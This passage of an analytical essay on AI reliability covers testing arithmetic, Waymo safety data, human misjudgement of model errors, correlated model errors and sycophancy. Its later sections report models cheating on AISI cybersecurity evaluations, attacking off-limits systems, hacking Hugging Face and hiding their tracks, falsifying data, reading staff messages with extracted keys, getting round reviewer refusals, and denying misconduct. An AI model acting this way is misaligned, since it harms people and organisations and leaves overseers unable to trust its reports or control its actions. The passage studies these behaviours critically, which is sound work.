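When α is 0.5, running the machine four times as long halves its average failure rate, and running it 100 times as long cuts that rate to a tenth. The machine's present failure rate is lower than the average because the average includes the early period, when it failed more often. The present rate is (1 − α) times the average, or half the average when α is 0.5.

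Duane's formula has the same form as Newell and Rosenbloom's power law of practice, possibly because rare faults affect the total much as slow learners affect an averaged learning curve. The chance that any one fault is still hidden falls exponentially, but common faults disappear long before rare ones, so the total has a long tail.

Suppose the refund agent starts with ten common faults, each of which causes one request in 1,000 to fail, and 1,000 rare faults, each of which causes one in a million to fail. Suppose too that every failure is immediately followed by a perfect repair.

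| Requests handled | Failures per 10,000 from common faults | Failures per 10,000 from rare faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Repairs made over the first 10,000 requests remove about 20 of the 1,010 faults and prevent ten of every eleven failures. Repairs over the next 90,000 requests remove about 85 more faults but prevent less than a tenth of the remaining failures. A forecast based on the early progress would therefore be far too optimistic.

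In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams found this pattern in faults that customers had run into in nine IBM products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use on one machine, while about 2% struck at least once every five years. In his figures for one product, that 2% caused roughly two thirds of all failures, and removing the rarest 60% of faults would have prevented only 2 or 3% of failures. Since a fix can introduce a new fault, Adams thought customers gained little by installing most fixes before they had met the problem.

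Language models may avoid part of this problem, because training can change how a model handles a whole class of requests, while correcting a line of code removes one fault. For example, a method that made a model less deceptive on three tests also made it less deceptive on a fourth. If a thousand rare faults share a cause, a good repair could remove many of them before any appear. But a repair that affects untested cases can also make them worse, as OpenAI's sycophantic update did.

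*The Moving Target* tested three successive versions of each of four open model families on five benchmarks of trustworthy behaviour. Scores changed between neighbouring versions by well more than chance would produce. The measure counts rises and falls alike, so it doesn't establish that the models got worse. Still, a company can't assume that a good score for one version holds for the next without testing again.

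### How much testing proves reliability

Suppose an agent fails a fraction *r* of requests, at random. The chance that it gets through *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below *r* needs enough requests to bring that chance down to 5%. For small *r*, this works out as

n ≈ 3/r

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the agent fails once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7. With two failures it becomes 6.3, and with three, 7.8. The last column of the table assumes a refund desk that handles 200 requests a day.

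| Claim about the failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1.5 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 15 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 41 years |

A person has to check every one of those requests. The rule also works only if the test requests resemble the ones the agent will receive later and nobody changes the agent in the meantime. Repairing the agent breaks the second condition. When the agent fails on request 2,900, the airline will want to fix the fault, but the repaired agent is strictly a new one, so its count starts again from zero.

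Even a clean record gives only modest assurance. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if a program has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a one-half chance of getting through another period of the same length. After 3,000 refunds without a mistake, the airline should think it about as likely as not that the next 3,000 will include one.

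Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

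### Driverless cars, the longest test so far

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In February 2023, about 14 years later, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's count, those miles included two collisions that a human driver would normally have reported to the police. Waymo reports a total of about 271 million miles by June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta.

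The company reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that the cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. A count as small as three could be low by chance, but by the arithmetic above the true average is unlikely to be more than eight, which would still be 86% below the human figure.

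The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that the company's researchers compare its cars with human drivers mainly on crashes with injuries, because the cars record every collision while people leave many small ones unreported. They take the human figures from police reports and include only comparable types of vehicle, road and area.

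The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the difference varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

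Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human drivers in these comparisons include distracted people and people in old cars. Much of the difference may therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which new cars with human drivers can also have. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that company totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but they count any physical contact. IIHS judged that only 22% of the reports it reviewed on automated vehicles described something a reasonable person would have reported.

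None of these objections seems strong enough to overturn the main finding. The independent study found a difference in the same direction as the company's study and of roughly the same size, and emergency braking is part of what makes a driverless car reliable, whoever invented it. The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, and even a record with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million. Waymo has also kept changing its software, so many versions drove those miles.

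The record looks less like a Duane curve than one might expect. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who are researchers at the company, reported an 85% reduction in injury crashes over 7.14 million miles to October 2023. Infobae puts the reduction over all 271 million miles at 82%. With an α of 0.4, the average crash rate should have fallen by about three quarters over 38 times as many miles, bringing the reduction to roughly 96%.

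Changes in the cities and in the human baseline could explain some of this. Another reason is that the company counts crashes regardless of fault, and repairing its software can't stop careless drivers from hitting its cars. Most of the growth in reliability may also have come before 2023, when people sat behind the wheel and the company could fix faults before they hurt anyone. Serious injuries did fall further. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction over the first 56 million miles, compared with 95% now, but both figures are based on a handful of crashes.

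### What general-purpose agents lack

Driverless cars are good evidence that years of repair can make an AI system dependable, at least for a limited task. Waymo's cars drive mostly on surface streets in cities the company has chosen, and each trip has a start, an end and a short list of things that must not happen. A general-purpose agent takes whatever request a user types, so its rare faults are spread over a much larger range of situations, and Adams's long tail of rare faults is probably much longer.

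A crash is also hard to miss. Sensors record it, and a federal order requires the company to report it. Waymo (2025) publishes downloadable files that list each crash's federal identifier and the miles driven in each city. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage. Outsiders would find it at least as hard to calculate an error rate for most companies' AI agents. Overpaid customers seldom complain, and no general rule requires companies to publish how many requests an agent handled and how many it got wrong.

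Testing before release can't fill this gap alone, because testers look for faults they have thought of. After security incidents in 2026, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not revealed how badly some of its models could behave, and that it had since added tests for that behaviour.

Waymo also expanded in stages. Its paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek, and to more than 500,000 by 2026. This meant that rare faults could appear while the fleet was still small. By contrast, a new version of a popular chatbot reaches nearly all its users within days, along with any rare faults. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a company that builds on one may find that its 30,000 clean requests were run on a model that is no longer available.

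An airline's refund desk is closer to a taxi service than to a general-purpose assistant, because the fare rules are written down, every payment leaves a record, and the airline can start the AI agent on refunds under $50, with staff checking each one. Fifteen days without an error would support a claim that the agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 on those small refunds. The airline would then need a new test before raising the limit, and another whenever the supplier changed the model.

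## Whether people can tell where an AI system will fail

An airline that gradually gives its AI refund agent more work has to choose which requests are safe to hand over, and its staff have to notice when the agent gets one wrong. People do both fairly naturally with a human clerk. A clerk who can sort out a refund for a party of nine on three airlines can surely refund a single cancelled ticket, because people usually learn the easy version of a job before the hard one. Professionals' skills can be uneven too, but the assumption that someone who can do the hard task can also do the easy one holds often enough that most people make it without thinking.

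People tend to assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones. They make the same assumption about AI, where it is less sound. A language model learns whatever its training text and practice tasks contain, in no particular order of difficulty, so it may solve competition mathematics problems and still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

### The Nature study of 2024

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how closely models' failures match what people expect. They studied 32 models: ten from OpenAI, ranging from the smallest GPT-3 to two 2023 versions of GPT-4; ten of Meta's LLaMA models; and twelve versions of BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project. Some had only been pre-trained, and others had been trained further to follow instructions or give answers that human raters prefer.

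The team asked the models to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions from basic to graduate level, and do office tasks such as reformatting data. Each question came in 15 wordings. A program sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the reply didn't answer the question. The team also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, and put all five kinds of task on a single scale of difficulty for humans.

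A model would score perfectly on the first measure, difficulty concordance, if it got everything right up to some level of human difficulty and everything wrong above it. An airline could then use the model only for questions up to that level. If a model's errors fall evenly on easy and hard questions, limiting it to easier questions would not reduce its error rate.

Prudence is measured by how many answers are correct or avoidant. Another measure is how many of a model's failures are wrong answers rather than avoidant ones.

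Prompting stability averages two probabilities: that a model that answers a question correctly in one wording also does so in another, and that a model that gets a question wrong in one wording also does so in another. If a model had the same chance *p* of success on every question in every wording, the average would be (*p* + (1 − *p*))/2, or one half, which the researchers rescale to 0. A model whose results never depended on the wording would score 100.

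Models failed more often on questions that people expected to be hard. But the newer and larger models improved mainly on the hard questions and kept making mistakes on easy ones. Even the latest model in each family had no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering, and mostly gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question. Models were not much more likely to decline to answer as questions got harder. Further training made them less sensitive to how questions were worded, though unevenly.

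The loss of avoidance was less serious than it sounds. Raw models often "avoided" a question by producing text that nobody could read as an answer, not by being cautious, and the later models sometimes said that they didn't know. But users can spot nonsense more easily than a fluent wrong answer.

The team also showed people the models' answers and asked whether each was correct. People often accepted wrong answers. This was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. People could recognise a question as hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that user supervision "is not the solution".

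That goes a little too far, because most of the participants were not experts. A refund clerk with the fare rules open, or a programmer with automatic tests, is better placed to catch an error. The study is good evidence that a quick look from an ordinary user doesn't reliably catch errors.

### The same weaknesses in newer models

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same weaknesses. Because these examples were selected, they show that the failures still happened but not how often.

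The best models got 96% to 98% of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right, and most errors came from misreading pictures. Models may therefore now be close to having the safe range that Zhou and colleagues looked for, at least on short written questions. But that range seems to include text and exclude pictures, which few people would guess from a model's skill at mathematics.

Whether a model declines to answer now seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.7 left far more questions unanswered than GPT-5.5, although both are highly capable models from the same year.

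Wording still affects reliability, but much less for the strongest models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models that obey an instruction also obey close variants of it. On one type of instruction, about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% to 88.0% when it also had to obey the variants. The score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. Seeing the smaller model keep to a word limit once is therefore weak evidence that it will keep to a similar one.

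Long answers can also mislead readers who check the opening and then trust the rest. *Reliability Scales Inversely* found that larger models' accuracy fell faster over the course of an answer. It also found that after a model made something up, the model's own uncertainty settled within one token (a word or part of a word), but the risk of further error lasted up to 23 times longer and could be detected only by comparison with a stronger model. A common automatic check, which samples several answers and looks for differences in meaning, flagged problems about 30% less often in these stretches, although they contained nearly four times as many fabrications. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures on scale come from models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, so the flagship models of 2026 may behave differently.

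### What people conclude from one answer

Before relying on a model, people usually ask it a few questions and generalise from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

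For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. The model predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

These habits can make the better model the worse choice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After a short trial, a user concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic and gives it nothing else, so all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, so a third of its answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost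 any pair of models in which the better one answers everything the weaker one can, provided people choose their questions badly enough.

People have made this kind of mistake with Llama 2, Meta's model with 70 billion weights. After seeing it correctly say what Hume thought morality was based on, some became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. In one story the narrator stabs somebody, and in the other a parent takes away a child's games, but the model answered incorrectly.

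To find out how often such trust is misplaced, the team scored each model on how well people's expectations matched its results. If *b* is a person's estimate of the probability that the model will be right, a right answer earns *b* points and a wrong answer earns α(1 − *b*), where α is larger when mistakes are more serious. A user should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the scores for four of the eight models, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

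| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

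The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the chance of error people would have assigned to the questions the model got wrong. The score is between 0.379 and 0.392 for all eight models, which means people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The gap of 0.013 could easily be noise, since it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimates from a program that imitates people.

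The scaling also removes the effect of how often each model is wrong. If people misplace their trust equally in two models, one that makes half as many mistakes does about half as much damage. The study better supports the more modest claim that people's trust didn't become better placed as models improved. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and people may have learned more about AI since.

### Why a second AI opinion adds less

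If staff can't tell when the agent is wrong, the airline might have another AI system check its work. Another copy of the same model would catch few of the mistakes the agent makes consistently. METR's agents, for example, tended to fail the same tasks on every run. A rival company's model ought to do better, since different people trained it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so choosing randomly among them would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the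 time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Suppose the refund agent gets 50 requests in 1,000 wrong, and a second agent is just as accurate. If their errors were independent, the second would also be wrong on two or three of those 50, and the two would give the same wrong answer less than once on average. But suppose the same requests tend to confuse both agents, so the second is wrong on 25 of the 50 and gives the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases. The agents will then agree on a wrong refund 15 times, and nobody will see a reason to check. The 25 is invented, but even half that number would let through several times as many errors as independence would.

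Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes than models from different companies. They also found that accurate models made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even after accounting for company and, where the data included them, design and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The researchers therefore calculated

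similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy.

Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of others without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers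 controlled for accuracy. A developer that uses one model to grade another may therefore overestimate its new model's reliability.

Some of the rise in shared errors may come from wrong answer keys in the tests. When two good models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, the test records a shared mistake. Such questions make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues checked a different explanation, that harder questions produce more similar answers, and found only a slight effect.

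Both studies also compare models with chance rather than with people, who can fall for the same tempting wrong answers as one another. Swain and Guttmann's handbook assumes that a closely linked second operator will miss about half the warnings the first has missed. Kim and colleagues cite one direct comparison, by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another far more than people's did. A second human opinion probably adds more than a second AI opinion, but how much more is unclear, especially if the two people had the same training.

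The same problem affects job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants to invite. About 20% of applicants received no invitation. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have received none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 human recruiters would also have turned many of them away. But if the models make the same mistake about someone, that person can't avoid it by applying to another firm.

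Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. The picture errors on Humanity's First Exam are consistent with shared blind spots, but the published scores don't show how often rival models gave the same wrong answer.

### Trusting the model that agrees

People also judge an adviser by how it treats them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

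Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of agreement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, as the Reddit community had. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Depending on the experiment, those who got agreement felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or put things right.

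They also rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, were 13% more willing to use it again, and trusted its competence 6% to 8% more, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study says the competence scale covers whether the chatbot is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Nobody can observe consistency in a single reply, so these participants were inferring it from something else, most likely from being told they were right. They called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as others said this of the critical one.

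The live experiment is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than the imagined disputes. The team told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have trusted the second version less because it condemned them whatever they had done, which would be sensible. In the imagined disputes, the critical reply matched what most people thought, and participants still trusted the flattering reply more.

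Training a model to be friendly can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average after they were trained for warmth, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. The *Science* study found that a warm style didn't make advice more persuasive, though it had some effect on how much people trusted the chatbot's morals.

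Developers can fix some of this. In work by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, a chatbot flattered less if it first turned the user's statement into a question. But developers have a reason to hesitate, because customers prefer the flattering version.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

People base their trust in an AI system on what they have seen it do, but whether it deserves that trust depends on what it will do next. Their trust is accurate when they see its errors. For example, an airline hears about it when its AI agent wrongly refuses customers, so it trusts the agent less. Customers who are overpaid or flattered don't complain, so the airline's trust stays high whether or not the agent deserves it. This suggests that AI may spread too slowly in work where mistakes are obvious and too quickly in work where they are hard to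 see, such as personal advice.

More capable systems can make people less watchful and still leave them better off. Suppose an airline's refund agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 requests and the staff catch 60, so 40 get through. Its successor makes only 10 errors, but the staff have come to trust it and catch just two, so eight get through. This gain lasts only while the airline gives the agent the same kind of work. If the lower error rate leads the airline to remove the agent's $50 refund limit, eight wrong refunds could easily cost more than the earlier 40.

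The airline can recheck a random sample of refunds rather than rely on its staff's impressions. Including refunds that nobody questioned would reveal overpayments as well as refusals. The airline can also slip a few deliberately wrong refunds into the queue and count how many the staff catch. If they catch two in ten, the airline knows that they miss most wrong refunds and can limit the agent's payments accordingly.

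## Whether more capable systems do what they were asked

Checking refunds at random would show the airline how many are wrong, but not always why. The agent may have misread a fare rule. Or it may have found that the booking system skips the fraud check on any refund marked "staff error", and started marking all its refunds that way because they then count as settled. A more skilled agent would misread fewer rules, but it might also find loopholes that a less skilled one would miss.

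Using such a loophole is called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way nobody intended. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Points work well enough as a measure for people because they know the aim of a race is to finish it.

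### Why skill could help or hurt

Reward hacking might decline as systems improve. A model that understands language better is more likely to recognize that the airline wants honest records as well as quick refunds. An agent that can settle a case properly also gains little by faking it. The Princeton group's finding that newer models broke fewer rules fits this view.

The same skills could also make matters worse. A model that programs better finds more holes in a program's tests, and one that picks up more clues about its surroundings can tell more often when it is being tested. If the score used in training is flawed, a stronger learner is also more likely to find the flaw.

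Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt showed this in a 2022 experiment with simulated tasks. In one, a program controlled some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys for everyone, but they rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged normally. Larger ones learned to stop their own cars so that the others could go faster, and the average journey became much longer. Because the reward stayed the same while the network grew, this is cleaner evidence than any comparison between commercial models, which differ in many ways. The experiment shows what greater capability does when the reward is wrong, but not how often developers choose the wrong reward.

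### Five models and a set of banned shortcuts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this behaviour in leading commercial models in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Each task has rules on what the model may attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by doing something forbidden or outside the task's scope, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Another language model read the record of every run and flagged the cheating. Because it may have missed some, AISI treats the cheating rates as minimums.

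Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the figures, which come from 475 runs per model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a good deal. The figures support this. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between one company's models could easily be due to chance. The gap between the companies, 12.7% for OpenAI's three models against 8.4% for Anthropic's two, is harder to explain by chance. Still, five models are too few to rule out a modest effect of capability.

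A set-up error had made one model's task impossible, but the model persisted and tried to reach AISI's test systems from a service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Constantin writes that most of the models would not admit they had done anything wrong. AISI's own account is a little milder. When it asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Either way, a supervisor can't depend on asking the agent what it did. Reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before acting, wasn't dependable either. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

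### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
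|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

None of the rules is clearly right, because a cheated attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do, counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out discards several of the long tasks that METR learns most from. An airline that wants to know whether a job will get done as it asked should count cheating as failure. For someone forecasting capability, the choice of rule changes the estimate by at least 18 months of progress, if horizons double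 every four months. METR relied instead on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR also warned that the wording of the task's instructions and the scaffold's prompts affects how often models cheat, so a high rate may partly reflect unclear rules.

### Willing, or merely able

A weak model may break few rules because it can't find a way to. The rate that testers observe is roughly

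breaches = (share of tasks where the system can break the rule) × (share of those where it does)

Suppose an airline's old refund agent notices the "staff error" loophole in 10 requests out of 100 and uses it in eight of them. Its successor notices it in 60 and uses it in 12. Breaches rise from eight to 12, although the new agent uses the loophole only 20% of the times it notices it, down from 80%. The airline's losses depend on the total number of breaches, but a forecast for the next agent, which may notice the loophole every time, depends more on disposition, meaning how often an agent uses the loophole when it notices it.

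AISI put models in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models imitated the outside world, so the tested models could not reach any real systems. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of runs. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the task's scope.

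These rates count completed attacks, so they reflect both skill and disposition. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might mean that it kept to the task or that it couldn't complete an attack. Some of the rise from Sol to Astra could come from skill alone, if Sol started attacks that it couldn't finish.

Changing the instructions gives a cleaner comparison, because the model and its skill stay the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, AISI found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. (The 60 runs are 12%, well below 29.2%. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the two figures probably come from different versions of the test.) The model can attack but mostly doesn't when the instructions state the limit, whereas a human clerk would know without being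 told that a difficult refund doesn't justify breaking into a supplier's computers.

Astra took some account of unwritten limits. In the runs AISI examined that were most likely to go wrong, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Agents have also exceeded their limits outside simulations. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that later that month agents in one of its own tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI attributes two of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's testing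 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. AISI thinks this lack of instructions may have contributed.

### Where the newer model behaves better

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra and shows what it would take to break each rule, because a rule that any model could break is a fairer test of disposition. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran the test on falsified data.

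| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What breaking the rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | Usually just repeating the command |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a blocked page | 64% | 19% | Some ingenuity |
| Attacked an off-limits system when stuck on a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% | Real skill, but less than the task itself |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% | Almost nothing |
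| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs | Almost nothing |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | Very little |

The fall can't be due to a lack of skill, because Astra is the more capable model. Needing fewer shortcuts doesn't fully explain it either. On the very hard tasks in the third row, Astra found a legitimate solution only 1.3% of the time, so it was stuck nearly as often as Sol, but it still left the off-limits system alone. This is the best-controlled of the six comparisons. OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face attack and says it didn't train the model on planted targets like these, although it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks.

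It also makes AISI's simulation harder to interpret. Both tests gave a model a hard security task with an unauthorized target within reach, but the same two models ranked in opposite orders. Good conduct on one test evidently doesn't guarantee good conduct on a similar one. OpenAI says that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

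The office test includes smaller models from Sol's family, which helps to separate the effect of capability from that of training. Without the rules on when to ask, GPT-5.6 Luna caused harmful outcomes in 19.7% of tasks, Terra in 13.5% and Sol in 18.8%. Luna is the weakest of the three on OpenAI's health benchmarks and Sol the strongest, so the rate didn't consistently fall as capability rose. Astra's rate was 3.4%, after OpenAI had changed its training at several stages, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

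The results are less impressive on the tasks most like the refund desk, which were deliberately tricky. With the rules in place, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of them. Sol did so in 7.4%, but the smaller Terra did about as well as Astra, at 4.6%.

OpenAI's largest test used 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. The company kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models, Astra and Sol, produce that turn with simulated tools. A monitor then graded the results for misconduct. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance.

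Lesser faults were far more common. The monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's at severity 1 or 2, which covers faults such as claiming more success than the work justified. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. In one severity-3 case, Astra was asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read staff messages.

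### Tests that the model recognises

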